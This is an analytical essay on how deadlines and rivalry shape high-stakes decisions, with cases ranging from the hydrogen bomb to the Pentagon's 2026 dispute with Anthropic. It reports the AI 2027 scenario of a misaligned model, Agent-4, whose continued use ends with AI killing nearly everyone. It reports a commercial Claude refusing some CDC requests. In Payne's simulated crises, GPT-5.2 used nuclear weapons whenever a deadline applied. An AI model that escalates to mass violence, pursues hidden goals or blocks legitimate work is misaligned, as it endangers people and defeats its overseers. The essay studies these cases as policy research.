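Restoring a suspended model deserves more debate than suspending it. Once a model is suspended, the developer is under pressure to restore it quickly, since customers are waiting, revenue is falling and a rival may be close behind, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. A developer could let a single duty officer suspend a model but require an outside reviewer's written opinion before restoring it. The reviewer would need access to the records and enough time to rerun the incident, but not a veto.

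## A rival's breakthrough

A developer with a rival close behind may restore a suspended model too soon. Governments feel similar pressure when another country makes a breakthrough, but any harm comes later, when the rival can do something that nobody else can counter. Leaders rarely know how long that will take, and those who assume the worst may stop listening to objections months before they need to.

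### The hydrogen bomb

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, held five days earlier. Scientists checked the evidence for almost three weeks before President Truman announced the test. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), many American physicists had expected the Soviet Union to need years longer, and Truman had expected decades.

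Some physicists, including Edward Teller, wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. It would get its energy from fusing light atoms and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

| Date | Days since Truman's announcement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 1949 | 0 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| October 30, 1949 | 37 | The government's scientific advisers oppose an all-out effort |
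| January 31, 1950 | 130 | Truman orders work on the bomb to go ahead |
| March 10, 1950 | 168 | Truman approves an all-out program |
| November 1, 1952 | Just over 3 years | The United States tests its first full hydrogen device |

The advisers were the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program. The committee's chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but unanimously opposed making one, arguing that such a bomb would be useful mainly for killing civilians. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, called it a weapon that was, in practical effect, "almost one of genocide." The committee also recommended more and better fission bombs, which would have given the country some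 answer to the Soviet test.

The agency's five commissioners then split three to two against a crash program. Truman asked three officials to advise him: David Lilienthal, the agency's chairman, who opposed the program; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who wanted it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who came to support it. On January 31 they spent about seven minutes with the president. When Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, Truman cut him short. According to Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

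The final meeting lasted seven minutes, but it followed three months of consultation. Opponents had put their case in writing while the decision was still open, and one of them attended that meeting. The dates support Hermann's classification of the American response to the Soviet test as deliberative, with extended time to decide.

Whether Truman was still open to persuasion is less certain. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he first heard of the weapon only in early October and complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. Two other events weakened the opponents' position that winter. A senator mentioned the secret project on television in November, and Truman told Lilienthal that the resulting excitement had left him no alternative. Then, a few days before the meeting, Truman learned that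 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to wartime spying for the Soviet Union, according to an article from Oxford University Press.

Truman's question also covered only part of the argument. Even if the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, they might not have one soon, and the United States might not need one to deter them. Lilienthal wanted the government to review how far it should rely on nuclear weapons before deciding on the bomb. Truman ordered such a review the same day he ordered the bomb, and officials delivered it 66 days later. Waiting for it would have delayed a 33-month project by about two months at most, and perhaps less, because Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until early 1951. The review called for a large military buildup, so it would probably not have changed Truman's mind, but he had time to wait for it.

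According to *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), Truman's letter to Lilienthal directed the agency only to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to be decided later. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that Truman told the public only that work would "continue", but that newspapers reported an order to build the bomb. After that, anyone who wanted to stop at a feasibility study would have had to argue for reversing a presidential decision.

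Herbert York, the physicist who first ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have held back from developing the hydrogen bomb without serious danger. It could have watched for a Soviet test and relied in the meantime on large fission bombs, including one of about 500 kilotons that it tested in November 1952. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in 1949, so American restraint might not have stopped them. In August 1953 they tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested one comparable to the American design. York's argument requires only that the United States could have caught up in time if they went ahead.

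### Sputnik

President Eisenhower faced a more public surprise on October 4, 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind.

Eleven days later, Eisenhower met a group of scientists who advised a lower-level defense office. Their chairman, Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, suggested that the president appoint a full-time science adviser. On November 7 Eisenhower named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to the post, and soon moved the whole group into the White House. Its members questioned expensive military projects, including a nuclear-powered bomber, and helped prepare for talks on a nuclear test ban. The law that created NASA followed in July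 1958, almost ten months after the launch.

Eisenhower therefore had more contact with advisers who challenged him after the rival's success than before it. He could stay calm more easily than Truman because American spy planes had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1956. He couldn't tell the public about the flights, and his opponents accused him of allowing a "missile gap" that turned out to favor the United States.

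The navy's satellite program shows the harm hurry could do. Engineers had scheduled a December launch as the first test of a complete Vanguard rocket, but after Sputnik the administration presented it as the American reply. The rocket rose about a meter and exploded on live television. An army team put a satellite into orbit eight weeks later.

### DeepSeek and the chip rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model worked through problems in steps before answering, as OpenAI's best models did, and anyone could download it. Investors reacted a week later, on Monday, January 27, when Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion. They sold partly because of how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training, but the company had published that figure with an earlier model in December, a month before the sell-off.

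President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model and said his company would bring some releases forward. Government decisions came more slowly:

| Date in 2025 | Days since R1's release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 11 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state government devices |
| April 9 | 79 | Washington tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell its H20 chip to China |
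| July 14 | 175 | Nvidia says that Washington has promised to grant those licenses |
| July 23 | 184 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |

The Texas ban was quick, but it was a small precaution that the state could easily reverse. Officials had discussed restricting the H20 before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek may have mainly strengthened an existing case. They reversed their decision on the chip within about three months. The panic had even less influence on the action plan, which Trump had ordered on January 23, four days before Nvidia's fall, giving his staff 180 days to produce it. No American official had to make an irreversible choice during the week of greatest alarm.

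Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul, speaking about Claude Mythos Preview, said that China was "three to five months behind us", according to Defense One (2026). That was a politician's estimate, offered as a reason for alarm. Such figures also depend on which models are compared. American companies have held back their strongest models, so comparing released models may understate their lead.

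No Chinese release in 2026 appears to have forced a decision in Washington within days. The closest case was the bank chiefs' meeting about Mythos Preview, but that was an American model and the bank chiefs did not have to decide anything.

### A lead as a time budget

A developer can use its lead over a rival to pause or to slow down. If it is two months ahead and the rival keeps working at the same speed, it can stop completely for two months before the rival catches up. It could instead use up the same lead by working at half speed for four months, or by diverting a tenth of its effort from progress to safety for 20 months.

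Some kinds of caution don't shorten a developer's lead. A company that withholds a finished model while it continues its research loses sales, but its rival gets no closer. Theft, however, can erase the whole lead in a day. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies, and found that the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. A developer that wants time to be careful therefore has to protect its weights as well as stay ahead.

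Leaders seldom know how long their lead is, and this doubt reduces what they feel able to spend. Suppose they think every length within a certain range is equally likely, and will accept a 10 percent chance that the rival overtakes them during a pause:

| What leaders believe about the lead | Average | Longest pause they will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Between 3 and 5 months | 4 months | 3.2 months |
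| Between 1 and 7 months | 4 months | 1.6 months |

The average is the same in every row, but the least certain leaders would pause for less than half as long as those who know the figure. Better intelligence about the rival could more than double the time budget, even if the rival's progress stayed the same. Surprises shorten it, because officials who have just underestimated a rival, as Truman's had in 1949, tend to give more weight to the shortest estimates in the range.

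Even in the last row, a week spent hearing objections doesn't risk the lead. A leader who believes a rival is one to seven months behind can truthfully say there is no time for a year's study, but there is still time to consult.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a decision made under this kind of time limit. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find circumstantial evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese company is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to vote on whether to keep using the model for research or to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the model and investigates, and humans stay in control.

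In the cautious branch, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, which makes the model easier to investigate. The president also moves computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, which extends its lead while the committee is using it up. Committee members who feared China could therefore have supported a short pause without giving up the race.

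Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the two-month lead and the speed of the investigation, so the story is not evidence that either is likely. Real investigators have been slower: they took 87 days to investigate the British test of July 2026. A two-month lead would have given them time to contain the model and take a serious first look, but not to finish the diagnosis.

### A century in a decade

So far the lead has been measured in calendar days. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that each of those days could soon bring much more change. They think that once AI can do most research as well as people, it will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technical progress in ten years or less.

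The argument starts with the supply of researchers. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort grows much faster. Each year, developers' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these changes could support about 25 times as many AI researchers each year. This growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small part of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

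Discoveries grow more slowly than the number of researchers, because the easy ones are made first and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times today's level. In their conservative case, where power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is an increase of about ten million times, far more than the 600 required.

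The main objection is that experiments limit the pace of research. Drug trials take time however clever the people who design them, and factories and laboratories cost money to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computing and simulation could advance without waiting for medicine, and that with so much thinking available, researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Even when they raise the effort required to 10,000 times, they still expect AI to exceed it. It is fair to doubt how long the trends will last, since the conclusion depends on extending them well past the range that anyone has measured. But the margin is so wide that growth could fall far short of their forecast and still produce a decade of very fast progress.

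They illustrate the speed by replaying the twentieth century ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, then takes about 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother throughout the crisis, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

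The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison speeds up people as well as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would still think, talk and learn at their usual pace while technology sped up. In their second comparison, technology develops at its historical speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Faster research would not have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. A spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14, 1962, analysts identified them the next day, and Kennedy heard on the morning of the 16th. Analysts working ten times as fast would have given him slightly more time. The rest of the 13 days were taken up by arguments among his advisers, ships crossing the Atlantic, Soviet crews preparing missiles, and messages that could take half a day to pass between the leaders. Research would have left Kennedy less time only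 by changing one of these, for example by producing missiles that crews could make ready in an hour.

The encryption discoveries of 2026 are a more recent test. AI sped up the mathematics but not the work of replacing keys and certificates, so even the companies that made the discoveries had months to take advice.

A fast decade would be more likely to overload leaders than to leave them only hours for each decision. Suppose a century brings 30 great decisions, such as those about new weapons or the legal status of AI, and each needs three months of a government's close attention. Together they would take up 90 months, or 7.5 percent of the century. If they all arrived in one decade, they would take up 75 percent of it. Each decision could still get its three months, but those periods would overlap, and the few advisers able to challenge a plan would have to work on several at once.

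The race between AI developers is the exception, because the research itself is at stake. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would contain 20 months of progress at the old rate. The leader would still have two months to spend on caution, but it would lose more with each month it spent and would find it harder to trust the rival to stop.

### What the players of Two Moonshots wanted

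Smith and colleagues also reported on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players again advised the president during a two-hour session. Players first learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

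Players needed to know whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims and judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Many also proposed helping American companies with investment, looser energy rules, or access to sensitive and even classified data. Players who feared China most wanted to slow its progress or speed up their own country's. Those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

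The players disagreed about how much time they had, largely because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Securitization theorists would recognize this pattern, in which the belief that ordinary rules had to be set aside rested on a technical judgment that nobody in the room could check.

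An expert able to examine the company's model for a few days would therefore have been unusually valuable, since the findings might have ended the argument about speed. Girven listed credible technical verification first among the needs that emerged from the exercise, which also included the ability to act quickly. Verification would give leaders a reason to act quickly or not to. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, add that governments could usually foresee the forces behind past shocks, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had failed to plan for their worst results. Before any company claims a breakthrough, a government can set up a team ready to test the claim.

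### The case for speed

The case for hurrying depends on what the first country to make a breakthrough could do with it. If AI can improve AI, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. The leader might also use its AI as a weapon. Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so complete that the victim couldn't strike back in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). A government that believed a rival was weeks from such an ability would have good reason to think each week of discussion was dangerous.

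A long pause could also reduce safety if the leading developer is more careful than its rival, because the rival could gain control of the most powerful systems. This is a serious concern, but it justifies protecting a lead only if the leader intends to use some of it for safety. Racing to gain two months adds no safety if the developer then refuses to pause for two weeks.

How long a first-mover advantage lasts is disputed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two views. In one, rivals will invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI might let a leader entrench its position permanently. Another RAND report treats the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks of the race. Because both are perceptions, a confident president can justify almost any choice by adjusting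 them.

Nuclear history supports the view that leads fade. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not gain permanent dominance from them. The comparison may not hold for AI, because an AI system might help design a better one, which an atomic bomb can't do.

Racing can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races in the game Intelligence Rising often ended with the losing bloc using military action to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Rival teams also often reached the most powerful systems at about the same time, so either several won or none did. These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who knew the game's rules well, and players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war. Still, a country that sees its rival racing toward a decisive weapon has the same reason to strike early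 as a country that fears losing its own such weapon. A visible, limited pause by one country might lower its rival's fear, provided the rival could tell that the pause was real.

### The incident channel

After the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled between Washington and Moscow, the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. The United States and China took a similar step for AI in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on Sunday, September 20, and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal. Both governments had confirmed an agreement by the following Saturday.

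Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they managed this while Trump was publicly dismissing new guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two governments' published texts use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about "SI incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents". "SI" is short for superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

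In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that their talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An official who receives a warning at night and doesn't know whom to wake will lose some of the time the channel was meant to save.

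The channel could help most when one country's AI does damage in the other and leaders there have to decide whether it was an attack. It would help less with a breakthrough, because neither government has promised to report one, and a warning about a dangerous model would also reveal how capable the model was. Sharing test methods may help more, because if each side could judge the other's models more accurately, its leaders would be less uncertain about the lead and could risk a longer pause.

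## Deadlines chosen by a decision-maker

Leaders often set deadlines that they could easily move, unlike the pace of a rival government in a race. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept new contract terms that the two had been discussing for months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive in a hurry, although nobody had set it a deadline. No attacker or spreading failure forced the timing in either case.

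### The Pentagon's Friday deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by early 2026 it was the only AI model on the military's classified systems. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person's involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

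In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged arguments and draft wording by email. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, by early July.

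Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He brought five senior officials, including the Pentagon's top lawyer, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. He praised Claude, then told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5:01 p.m. on Friday (the California court gives the time as 5:00). If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would do one of two things:

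- It might declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who could sabotage military systems, and shut it out of defense work.
- It might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

The first threat treated Claude as too dangerous to use, and the second treated it as too valuable to lose.

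| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday, February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| Friday, February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out |
| A little over an hour later | Hegseth orders the supply-chain designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
| Monday, March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memo on the risk |
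| Tuesday, March 3 | Hegseth formally makes the designation |
| Wednesday, March 4 | Anthropic receives notice, and Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |
| Monday, March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |

Hegseth's main reason was that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions or object to particular uses. He had some grounds for concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a December meeting, that officials would call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits, which would be unworkable in a fight. The Pentagon also believed Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which Amodei denied. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked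 with the government to fix the problem.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose human targets by itself. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the military, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

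### What another week would have cost

A reasonable person on either side of that argument could wonder why it had to end on Friday. The best case for a fixed date is that open-ended talks favor whichever side prefers the existing terms, which was Anthropic. A defense official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now". American forces also began striking Iran the next day, Saturday, February 28, and a commander would prefer not to start a war during a dispute with the supplier of an important tool.

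If Anthropic was likely to sabotage its model, the deadline didn't remove that danger, because Hegseth's own order kept Claude in military use for up to six months. Another week of talks would have extended that period by about 4 percent. There was also little danger of losing the deal, since Michael was still sending draft wording five days after the deadline.

Hegseth would have lost some credibility by letting the deadline slip. His next deadline would have been harder to enforce, and the Pentagon was discussing similar terms with OpenAI and Google, which were surely watching. But Hegseth created this problem by announcing the deadline.

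A week could also have corrected a factual mistake. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and said that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding. The government's lawyers later stopped making that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. One technical briefing before the designation might have been enough to correct the mistake.

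Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Suppose a mistaken designation would do $2 billion of harm, and a week of checking had a one in ten chance of preventing it. The week would then be worth $200 million, so waiting would make sense unless each day of delay did more than about $29 million of harm. Nobody has pointed to harm from delay on that scale. However, nearly all of the $2 billion would have fallen on Anthropic and its customers, so a decision-maker who counted only his own department's losses would have much less reason to wait.

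### What the designation laws require

The Pentagon used two laws, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Section 4713, from a 2018 law covering all agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who the government must fear | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Findings in writing | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same |
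| Advice beforehand | Procurement or other relevant officials, and a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | A recommendation and consultation inside the government |
| Warning to the company | The law itself requires none | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| If the matter is urgent | No exception needed for notice | Notice can come afterward |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |

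Both laws require a secretary to consider whether a smaller step would do, much as a challenging adviser might ask. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which smaller steps the Pentagon considered and why it rejected them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported Anthropic in court, argued that these requirements show Congress did not want agencies to have an open-ended power to shut out suppliers.

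Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice and the company's hearing after finding that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but the agency head must then hear the company as soon as practicable. This exception is sensible for a supplier caught planting malicious code, but harder to apply to one that has openly turned down a contract term.

In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon could have taken the obvious milder measure and stopped buying Claude. An article in Lawfare argued that the government needs no extraordinary powers to do that. The Pentagon replied in court that ending its own purchases would not have dealt with contractors who use Claude in their products. That is a fair point, but Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and the California court noted that ordinary procurement rules also cover subcontractors.

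### Two courts on urgency

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case. She held that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, had denied the company a constitutionally required hearing, and had violated Section 3252. She wrote that a government can sometimes act before holding a hearing, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before officials froze it, but that the Pentagon had shown no comparable need. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, so it could hold a hearing before acting on a possible fault in a future version.

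The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described how the Pentagon had made its decision:

- Officials asserted that no milder measure would work, but left no record of having considered one.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.
- He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Lin compared this with an earlier Supreme Court case in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy.

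The choice of Michael mattered most for the quality of the decision. The rules give the assessment to an official with no stake in the contract talks. Michael had spent three months arguing with Anthropic, so he was poorly placed to judge whether the company was hostile. The government's lawyers called such errors harmless and said Hegseth was undoubtedly committed to his course of action. Lin answered that Hegseth might still have changed his mind with more complete information.

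The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected to her ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed that officials cannot end a court's review just by citing national security. But he thought the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to replace Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't hear from the company first.

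The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability might itself justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

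Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. The limits Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, he wrote, and the dispute over a military operation had left officials unsure that Claude would work when needed. He also held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and then given it a fair opportunity to contest it. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not on its opinions about regulating AI.

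Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the Clearinghouse's summary is probably missing a "not".

The two rulings differ partly because the laws do. Lin found no sign that Anthropic was an "adversary", whereas Section 4713 refers to "any person". But the courts also disagreed about whether the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted. Katsas's view is easier to defend when a later hearing is prompt and can change the result. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the notice on March 4 but the determination only on March 19, after it had sued. The court's docket shows that the company reported receiving the Pentagon's answer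 to a request for reconsideration on June 4, three months after the notice. Officials had allowed three days for negotiation before the decision but took far longer to review it afterward, and by then Hegseth had announced that it was final.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law instead of what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s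 Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors were even freer than Hegseth to choose when to act, since there were no prolonged talks and no imminent war. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft, the company's largest investor, only shortly before the public.

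Helen Toner, one of the four, gave their reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, he had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had also brought them evidence about his conduct. If she is right, the board could not supervise the company properly. That is a serious problem, but it had lasted for years.

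OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had the power to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had moved quickly and did not warn key stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. OpenAI published only this summary and announced Altman's return to the board the same day, so it had an interest in how the findings looked. But Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, has since testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

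Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything. They thought they would be unable to remove him once he found out, so each person they consulted added to the risk. If each person they told had a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, the chance that nobody leaked would be 86 percent with three people, 60 percent with ten, and only 21 percent with thirty.

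The risk of a leak limits how many people a board can consult more than how long it can think. Toner described weeks of discussion among the directors before the vote, and they consulted lawyers. They could also have asked one or two people who knew the staff and investors well to argue against the plan in confidence. They most needed to hear about the likely reaction, since according to OpenAI's summary they didn't expect the dismissal to destabilize the company.

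By Monday, November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The directors now had a real deadline, because the company would have been worth very little by the end of the week if it had lost nearly all its staff. They agreed late on Tuesday that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

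This deadline was also chosen, but by the employees rather than the directors who had to meet it. The employees could have waited another month, but the directors couldn't make them do so. A deadline that one side can move may be as fixed for the other side as a missile's flight time. The directors' own decision had cut the time they had from as long as they liked to about two days.

They might have kept more of it by placing Altman on leave during an inquiry with a published end date. This could have caused the same revolt, but the directors could have ended the leave without admitting that they had dismissed him wrongly, and employees would have had a reason to wait. But Altman was popular, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success. A slower process might have failed to remove him at all, as Toner feared. That would have been a bad result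 for the directors if they were right about him, though perhaps no worse than what happened.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may soon ask AI models for advice on decisions like these, and some models behave very differently when they face a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no explicit deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had an explicit deadline, such as a date on which the side that was behind would lose for good.

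The results below leave out the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was cautious, and its rivals learned that they could safely push it. In every game with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. On the scale Payne used to score the options, nuclear threats and displays start at 125, battlefield nuclear use starts at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

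In two deadline games, GPT-5.2's moves led to all-out nuclear war, though it had not chosen that. It had picked a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and it did so both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose its own. The deadlines did change the players' incentives. A player losing an open-ended game can hope to recover later, so it loses little by holding back. On the last turn before a deadline, a losing player gains nothing by holding back, and its opponent will have little or no chance to respond. Half the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit.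 In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then struck on the 19th, giving as its reason the need to force a halt before turn 20.

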